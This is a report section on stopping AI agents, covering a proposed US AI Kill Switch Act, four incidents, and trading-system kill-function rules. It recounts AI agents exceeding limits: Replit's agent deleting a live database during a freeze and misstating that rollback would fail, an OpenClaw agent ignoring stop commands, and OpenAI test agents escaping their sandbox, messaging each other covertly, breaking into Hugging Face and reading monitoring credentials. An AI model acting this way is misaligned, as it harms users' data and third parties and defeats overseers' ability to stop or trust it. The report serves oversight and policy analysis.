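The NCSC intends to replace the interim advice with formal guidance. Legislation may follow, but probably not on technical stops. In TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was likely to include AI protections focused on reporting and disclosing incidents. An executive at Okta hoped that the bill would also cover kill switches, which Okta sells.

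### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would go further than the European law by requiring a "technical capability" to stop an AI system. A written procedure without working controls would not be enough. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

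The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

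The refund shop would have no duties under the bill, because it only rents a model. The AI company that supplies the model might be covered, and would then have to maintain four capabilities:

| Capability | What the AI company could do | Effect on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Stop the model from producing any output | It can't choose new steps, but queued refunds still go out |
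| Terminate user access | Close customers' access to the model | It stops, along with the shop's other agents that use the model |
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | Block only the risky activity | It stops alone, if the AI company can tell it apart |
| Shut down the technology | Take the whole system out of service | It stops, as do other customers' agents that use the model |

The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to issue the rule requiring these capabilities. It would have 180 days to issue voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to build the controls before they saw the standards. The bill doesn't set a maximum time to halt or a schedule for testing.

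The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing the model down, limiting users' access or the model's computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The department only has to consider requiring these measures. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill more strongly, as requiring developers to be able to "throttle" their systems and establishing a graduated response.

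### Emergency orders and penalties

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident is any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
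- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Even if every payment were wrong, the refund agent would need about 19 months to cause $100 million in damage. The definition of a loss of control has no such minimum. If a fraudster's hidden instruction made the agent send him $60, a literal reader could say that the system had pursued an unintended goal.

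After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks this through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. Few of the other laws and guidelines on stopping AI provide for such independent verification.

The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a petition not answered by then is considered denied. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify when an order expires.

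Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned the minimum $500 million a year from the system would lose that amount in 25 days. Minor violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them.

### The exclusion for testing

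Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" are not covered incidents. The exclusion makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and a company that expected a shutdown order every time a model misbehaved would have a reason to test less.

But the exclusion may also leave out the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Lieu's office cites in support of the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties.

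The department could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not part of one. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of its evaluation. Lawmakers could settle the matter by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects outsiders.

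### Other proposals and the calendar

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants a vote before then. In October, he and Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, supported a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill lapses, Lieu could reintroduce it in January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

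The Stop Rogue AI Act is less direct. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), its sponsors announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later. It would have NIST develop ways to discover and control agents, including guidelines for tracking them, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. These measures would help a company find the agent it needs to stop.

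The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is mainly about audits and risk assessments. WLRN reports that it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". H.R. 9917, by contrast, deals with systems already in use.

Some states are acting through the rules for their own purchases. On 23 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered the development of safeguards for buying AI, including independent safety reviews and "consideration" of a kill switch for certain systems, MeriTalk reports. Officials could comply without requiring a switch, as long as they had considered one.

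### Objections to a provider-wide shutdown

Shutting down one model could disrupt every service that depends on it. If the AI company switched off the refund agent's model because of an incident at a power plant, the shop's claims would pile up even though its own agent was working properly. A hospital using the same model could have much more serious problems.

The sponsors answer with the graduated response, which is meant to match the measure to the severity of the incident. The bill also directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule. Their answer would be stronger if the milder measures were mandatory, because a company that has built only a full shutdown can't slow its model down when the government asks. Businesses that depend on the model would still need their own fallback.

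Others object to the power the bill gives the government. Charles (2026) claims in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that it would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". This is an overstatement, because the Secretary must establish that an incident occurred, consult two other officials, choose a proportionate measure and report to Congress. But the definition of a loss of control is broad enough to cover minor failures, and the company's first appeal goes to the official who gave the order. Requiring a minimum level of harm and setting an automatic expiry date would limit the power while keeping it usable in an emergency.

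Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and process. His office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If officials will shut systems down anyway, a law written for that purpose at least gives companies a known route of appeal.

A government order may also come too late to stop a fast intrusion. Officials have to learn of the incident, consult each other and contact the company, while an agent can act within seconds. The bill gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident, enough time for the refund agent to make 43,200 payments worth about $2.6 million.

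The bill's main protection against a fast failure is therefore its requirement that companies keep their own controls, which they can use without waiting for an order. A company could also make these controls automatic, and Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But the bill doesn't require automatic triggers, so a company could comply even if its engineers had to stop the model by hand.

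The objection about copies is harder to answer. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, and Axios notes that there is "no single plug to pull". An AI company can stop all of its own servers, but it can't stop a copy that someone else runs. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer has no access to cut off. The same is true if a thief copies the weights, or if an agent sends them to an outside server.

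H.R. 9917 does little about copies outside the developer's control. When the department updates the definitions, it has to consider how companies make model weights available, and the bill counts a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. But neither provision gives anyone a way to stop a copy that is already running elsewhere. ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls it a step in the right direction and says more work is needed. Stopping these copies would have to involve whoever runs the computers, such as a cloud provider that can switch off the machines.

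## What happened when AI agents had to be stopped?

Only a few incidents show what happens when someone needs to stop an AI agent. Four are public in enough detail to follow from the first order, if there was one, to the repair. In two, the agent kept acting after its owner had told it not to. In a third, the agent did its damage in nine seconds. In the fourth and largest, OpenAI's staff investigated a warning and let the test continue, and two weeks later the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

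### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs an online service where people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it, including any changes to the app's database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an app and had declared a "code and action freeze". He was relying on the freeze to stop the agent, but it consisted of instructions to change nothing without his permission, and the agent could still alter the live database.

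Lemkin had ordered the freeze before the trouble began, so the decision to stop the agent was not delayed. The agent deleted the live database anyway. The incident has no time-to-halt figure because the freeze never took effect and the deletion was finished before he found out.

The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the data by hand. This supports Lu's case for checking a shutdown with a verifier that the agent can't influence.

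Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised changes, including automatic separation of development databases from live ones and a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit. With both changes, software would enforce the freeze instead of relying on the agent to follow an instruction in the conversation. The refund shop could do the same by revoking the agent's payment credential during a freeze.

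### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, connected it to her email and told it to check with her before acting. The agent began deleting emails without asking.

Yue typed several commands on her phone to stop the agent, but the deletions continued. She then ran to the computer and stopped the agent by ending its process.

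Stopping the agent therefore took the time she spent typing plus the time she needed to reach the machine. Press reports put the loss at more than 200 emails, but there is no exact figure. It is unclear how many she recovered.

Yue said her inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited input, and that her instruction to ask first was lost in the process. If so, the model no longer had the instruction and therefore did not override it. That doesn't explain why her new commands also failed. They may have been queued, as in-band messages can be.

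Unlike Lemkin, Yue had an out-of-band stop that worked, but she couldn't use it from where she was. A company can easily make the same mistake. If the refund shop's only dependable switch were on a server in the office and the on-call engineer lived half an hour away, the agent could pay 60 more refunds, worth $3,600, before the engineer arrived.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent it was using deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. According to the founder, Jer Crane, this took nine seconds.

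Staff could in principle have closed the program or revoked the credential it was using, but nobody did, because nine seconds was too short to notice the deletion, understand it and react. A faster switch would hardly have helped, because the agent deleted the data by sending a request to Railway, the hosting company. Stopping the agent after Railway had carried out that request would not have brought the data back.

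PocketOS lost its live data and the backups it would normally have used. Its supplier, Railway, later restored the data, so PocketOS's recovery depended on what Railway was able and willing to do. The refund shop similarly depends on the payment service to hold its queue.

A safeguard would have had to work before the request or after it. Beforehand, PocketOS could have given the agent a credential that could not delete databases, or required a person to approve each deletion. Afterwards, a delay before the deletion became final would have given staff time to cancel it. The six cyber agencies had this kind of distinction in mind when they suggested setting safeguards according to how reversible an action is.

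The refund agent can do less damage in nine seconds, because it makes at most one payment in that time. But if the payment service accepted a file of 1,000 refunds in one request, the shop could pay out $60,000 as quickly as PocketOS lost its database.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, June to July 2026

The fourth case involved many agents and several failed chances to intervene. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents in the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

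OpenAI's on-call staff could advise ending a test run, and its security staff could revoke the agents' credentials or take a shared service offline. They seem to have lacked a quick way to halt every run of a given type at once, since OpenAI's technical report lists tools for this among those it is now developing. Hugging Face could not end the agents' processes, which ran on OpenAI's computers, so it could only shut the agents out of its own systems.

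The first decision came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a scan of OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software store and using it to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

That advice is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that sets off alarms, and OpenAI would have lost the results by ending it. But the responders already knew that the agents were using a shared service in a way nobody had intended. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents reach the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or what it meant.

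OpenAI intervened only after the agents had overloaded the software store and caused an outage late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found unauthorised accounts with administrator rights, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

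The credentials had stopped working, so the problem was not the slow revocation that Leon measured. The agents found another route because OpenAI had restarted the tests without understanding the behaviour behind the first one. It is therefore also doubtful that a stop on 27 June would have done more than postpone the break-in, unless staff had used the time to find out what the agents were doing and why.

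Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses AI to sort security alerts. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In its first public statement about the case, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies made contact.

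But that did not stop the agents. From 13 to 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests turned back to OpenAI's internal network. OpenAI received another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. These included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, and a monitor that an agent can access is a weak basis for an out-of-band stop.

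### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose model had driven the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents were linked to the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them in the break-in, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. According to OpenAI's technical report, two of the credentials matched, and Hugging Face's investigation had also found traces of OpenAI's software store.

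The table gives the main delays, calculated from the dates and times in OpenAI's report. The one exception is the time of the last recorded attacker action at Hugging Face, which comes from that company's reconstruction, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June | OpenAI starts stopping the runs, 19 July | 22 days |
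| Credentials revoked, 5 July | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | About 2 days |
| Last recorded attacker action at Hugging Face, 13 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, 20 July | About 7 days |
| Alert at 12:03 UTC, 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Same alert, 19 July | Last identified copy of the model family shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

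The refund agent would make 668 payments, worth $40,080, in the time between the alert on 19 July and the first stops. Hugging Face's own time to halt is harder to establish because its notice does not record when staff first noticed the intrusion or ordered anything shut down.

Weekend timing may have played a part. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing, but Hugging Face's improvements include paging a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The timing makes the NCSC's suggestion to start experiments during office hours seem sensible.

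Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all workloads using the family of research models were shut down. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack. It then found another version from the same family still receiving a small amount of traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, six days after the teams had reported a complete shutdown.

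### What the two companies lost and recovered

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI lost control of part of its research infrastructure and had to rebuild it, but reported no effect on customer data or products.

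Both companies could rebuild machines and replace credentials, but they couldn't undo the fact that private data had been copied. OpenAI began removing files that the agents had left on an outside service, which limits further exposure but doesn't rule out that someone else had already read them. These steps are compensating actions, in the sense used for the refund agent.

During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days. A shutdown procedure that relies on an AI service for the investigation should therefore include a test of whether the service will process this kind of evidence.

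### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI admitted that weak escalation had contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models using unintended strategies to solve hard tasks. The difference matters because a security team looks for an intruder to shut out, but these attacks were coming from the company's own test.

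The new response plan covers both kinds of problem. It sets out which behaviour staff must escalate at each level of severity, which teams must take part, and who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. The triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and OpenAI had evidence of both by the end of June.

The rule described earlier might have changed the decision of 27 June. It has staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The scan was real, so they could not have shown the alert was false, and "stopping is not required" would not have been enough reason to continue. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and it's unclear whether OpenAI would have rated a network scan during a hacking test that severe.

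On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at about 12:33 UTC, roughly two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages do not respond.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had used what it learned in the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising the types of behaviour in this incident. A test on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one in June.

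In November 2026 the company announced a central stop for its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives a unique number.
2. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still authorised.
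3. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a person tells Control Room to mark the number as terminated.
4. The software running the model refuses the job's later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store that helps the system handle the large number of checks. In effect, the job holds a very short lease on the model, and the model stops producing output if Control Room itself fails.

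Control Room has an advantage over a stop in the harness because it doesn't depend on the program that runs the research job. But according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, that program may keep running after it loses access to the model. Any program that an agent has already started on somebody else's server could also keep running. The 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives, so Control Room would have cut at most a small part of the 22 days between the first alert and the stop. It would also have been too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

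A more recent incident suggests that OpenAI now decides more quickly, or at least more cautiously. On 20 September, monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company now says that its system automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff if a research model reaches the internet. A person then decides whether the work may resume, whereas in June a person had to decide to stop it.

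### How far the evidence goes

Four incidents are too few to show how often stops fail. They are also an unusual selection, because a deleted database attracts more attention than a routine halt. If the refund shop stopped its agent after two wrong payments, it would have little reason to tell anyone. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

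The main sources are the people involved. Lemkin, Yue and Crane each described their own experience, which was limited to what one user could see. OpenAI investigated its own conduct and faces legal action over it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is independent journalism, but its timeline comes from OpenAI's report. Hugging Face's logs can be used to check what happened in the intrusion, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in June. Outside researchers examined how the models behaved, but not why nobody stopped them.

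OpenAI's own accounts also give different dates for the revocation of the agents' credentials. The technical report dates it to 5 July, while the timeline in the company's summary lists it under 8 July, so a reader of the summary might think the agents got back online on the day they lost their credentials. Willison, working from a talk that OpenAI gave in August, puts it under 4 July. The technical report's detailed log makes 5 July the most credible date.

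There may be many more cases. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count doesn't show how many of the incidents involved a failed attempt to stop an agent. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, which could eventually produce better records.

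None of the four cases tested a dedicated kill switch of the kind companies now sell for business agents, so they provide little evidence about how reliable those products are. They are better evidence of where a stop can fail, as the last table shows using the six links of the chain.

| Case | Link that failed | What went wrong | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Act | The freeze was an instruction, and the agent kept its access | Rollback restored the data |
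| OpenClaw | Act | Typed commands did not halt the deletions | The owner ended the process at the machine |
| PocketOS | Detect and decide | Nine seconds left no time for either | The hosting company restored the data |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Decide | Staff traced the activity and let the run continue | The monitoring tool raised an alert |
| OpenAI, 5 to 8 July | Recover | Tests restarted before staff understood the agents' behaviour | Revocation and the rebuild closed the first route |
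| OpenAI, 19 to 29 July | Decide or act, then verify | The first stops took over five hours, and staff missed one version of the model | Staff stopped the test and later found the remaining version |

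## What does algorithmic trading show about mandatory kill functions?

Regulators wrote rules for stopping autonomous share-trading software long before anyone sold a kill switch for AI agents. A trading algorithm decides when to place an order, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. It can lose money far faster than the refund agent, and regulators have investigated some of these failures in detail. The programs described below followed fixed rules rather than using an AI model to choose their next step, which should have made them easier to control.

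### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers had asked for. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million.

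The fault came from an update in late July, when a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The update reused the setting that had switched this function on, so when orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it sent out new orders without checking whether the customer's order was complete.

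Knight had a chance to catch the fault before it lost any money. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails referred to SMARS and named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell why, because it held positions from several sources. Elsewhere in the firm, one group did have software that automatically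 shut down some of its trading strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight also had no procedure for this kind of incident, so its technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still contained the old function, and they began to send runaway orders too. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is safe, which is hard for staff to judge while the firm is losing $10 million a minute. If someone had disconnected SMARS after five minutes without knowing the cause, the loss would have been about $51 million at the average rate.

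The SEC criticised Knight's lack of automatic limits and wrote that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A written rule that a second person must check each installation could have prevented the incident.

### The rule that already applied to Knight

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. A switch that someone presses after noticing a problem would not meet this requirement. The broker must also document its controls and procedures and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year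 that the controls and procedures comply with the rule.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year by August 2012, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data to generate live quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from other systems.

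Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The company had reviewed its controls, and its chief executive had signed a certificate, yet no one had noticed that the $2 million limit couldn't stop an order. A company that lists its AI agent's safeguards without testing them together could make the same mistake.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

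On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK.

A trader could not override the order system's hard blocks but could dismiss the warnings from its soft blocks. The mistaken basket triggered both, and the system listed all 711 messages in a window that showed 18 lines at a time. Hard blocks accounted for 65 of the messages and soft blocks for 646, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of large UK financial firms. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings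 with one click, without scrolling through the list.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

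Citigroup sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and lost about $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of trading.

This is a rare case in which hard and advisory controls were applied to the same error at the same time. The hard blocks cancelled every order that exceeded their limits, 56% of the basket by value, while the soft blocks stopped nothing. Both regulators criticised the design of the warning window, and one clear message might have worked better than 711. But the trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

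The trader was confident after checking a field that normally showed the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the system multiplied 58 million units by a default price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million, which looked like the intended sale. The missing data also affected the soft block on the basket's total value. Its warning contained no figure, only a message that the system couldn't find the value.

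The hard blocks also had a serious weakness, because they applied to individual orders and allowed each one to be as large as $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the whole intended basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in 2013, and the limit was $4 billion on the day of the error. The FCA found that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

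### How long the cancellation took

Trading began at 08:56:40. The trader noticed the problem about ten minutes later, at 09:07, and took another three and a half minutes to cancel the orders, succeeding at 09:10:30 "after several attempts". The FCA does not explain why the first attempts failed. A kill switch that worked within a second of the trader's discovery would have shortened the incident by about a quarter.

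The execution algorithm limited the damage during those minutes because it sent the orders to exchanges in small pieces, to spread the sales over the rest of the day. This was a normal trading method, not a safety measure, but it worked as a rate limit. If the algorithm had tried to sell everything at once, the trader would have had much less to cancel at 09:10.

The monitoring teams did not stop the trade. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the orders started. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Meanwhile, its staff were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, received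 no reply and followed up four hours later.

The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added the $4 billion block on baskets in London and reduced the limit on each order to $250 million.

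### What the European rule requires

The EU's rule is more explicit about stopping. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately in an emergency, on every venue it trades on. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The UK kept the rule after it left the EU.

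Article 12 concerns orders that have left the firm but have not yet led to a trade. For the refund shop, the closest equivalent is cancelling the 40 refunds in the payment queue, which most kill switches for AI agents wouldn't do. Article 12 alone doesn't prevent an algorithm from sending new orders a moment later. Article 14 addresses this by requiring arrangements to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market.

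*Kill functionality* (2017), from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, explains that a kill function can combine "both procedures and switches", since a firm may use several trading systems. But a single decision by the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any chosen group of them, immediately. A procedure would therefore fail if five managers each had to agree to stop their own system. The refund shop could meet this test if one instruction from the duty manager led the engineer to stop the agent and the payment service to hold the queue immediately.

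RTS 6 surrounds the kill function with other duties. The table shows the main ones, with a possible equivalent for the refund agent.

| Part of RTS 6 | What a trading firm must do | Possible equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 2 and 3, staffing | Employ enough skilled staff, and keep compliance staff in contact with whoever can use the kill function | Someone on duty who understands the agent and can reach the engineer |
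| Articles 9 and 10, annual review | Assess the systems each year and test them and their controls at twice the highest volume of the past six months | A yearly test of the stop at four refunds a minute |
| Article 12, kill functionality | Cancel unexecuted orders immediately | Cancel all queued refunds |
| Article 14, continuity | Have a policy on using the kill function, plan for outstanding orders, and test the arrangements yearly | A rule on who may stop the agent, and clerks to take over its claims |
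| Article 15, automatic limits | Block orders that are too large or too numerous, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | A refund cap, and a pause after a set number of payments until a manager restarts the agent |
| Article 16, monitoring | Watch trading in real time and generate alerts within five seconds | An alert about a refund without a return before the next payment, 30 seconds later |

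RTS 6 sets a time limit for alerts to appear, which NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do not, but it sets no limit for a person to respond. Citigroup's 284 alerts all appeared within six seconds, but they had no effect because nobody passed them on.

Under the regulation, a firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it. This is slow, but it prevents a trader who made a mistake from also approving the order.

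### How often kill functions are used, and how often they fail

There seem to be no public figures on either question. The available evidence is about how many firms have kill functions and about failures serious enough for a regulator to describe.

Kill switches are common in the industry. In a survey reported by Markets Media, a trade publication, every futures broker that responded said it had a kill switch "or other means" to stop orders. The results didn't show how well these controls worked.

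The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is more independent. The regulator examined ten trading firms' own assessments against RTS 6 and found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in documentation and responsibility. Some firms had outdated policies, and it was sometimes unclear who was in charge of a control. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they made progress. ESMA was less positive about EU firms and called their practices on pre-trade controls "often divergent and not always robust". Neither regulator published figures on how often firms used their kill functions.

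The PRA's notice contains more direct evidence from inside one firm. In May 2021 a Citigroup system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. Citigroup's technical staff asked the responsible desk for approval, then cancelled the original order by hand, which ended the flood by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that would take about half an hour, so the system had probably started sending them more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

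An automatic control against duplicate orders should have prevented this. Four months earlier, staff had switched off a different check because another system already performed it, and a software bug disabled the duplicate control at the same time. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing because they relied on notifications from the disabled control. The manual stop worked but took up to 18 minutes, enough time for the refund agent to make 36 payments worth $2,160.

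In 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave the firm unable to monitor effectively when staff activated a kill switch and resumed business. In 2020, they reported that managers in one part of the business did not check when traders overrode soft blocks. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of price quotes without the approval that the firm's policy required. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit.

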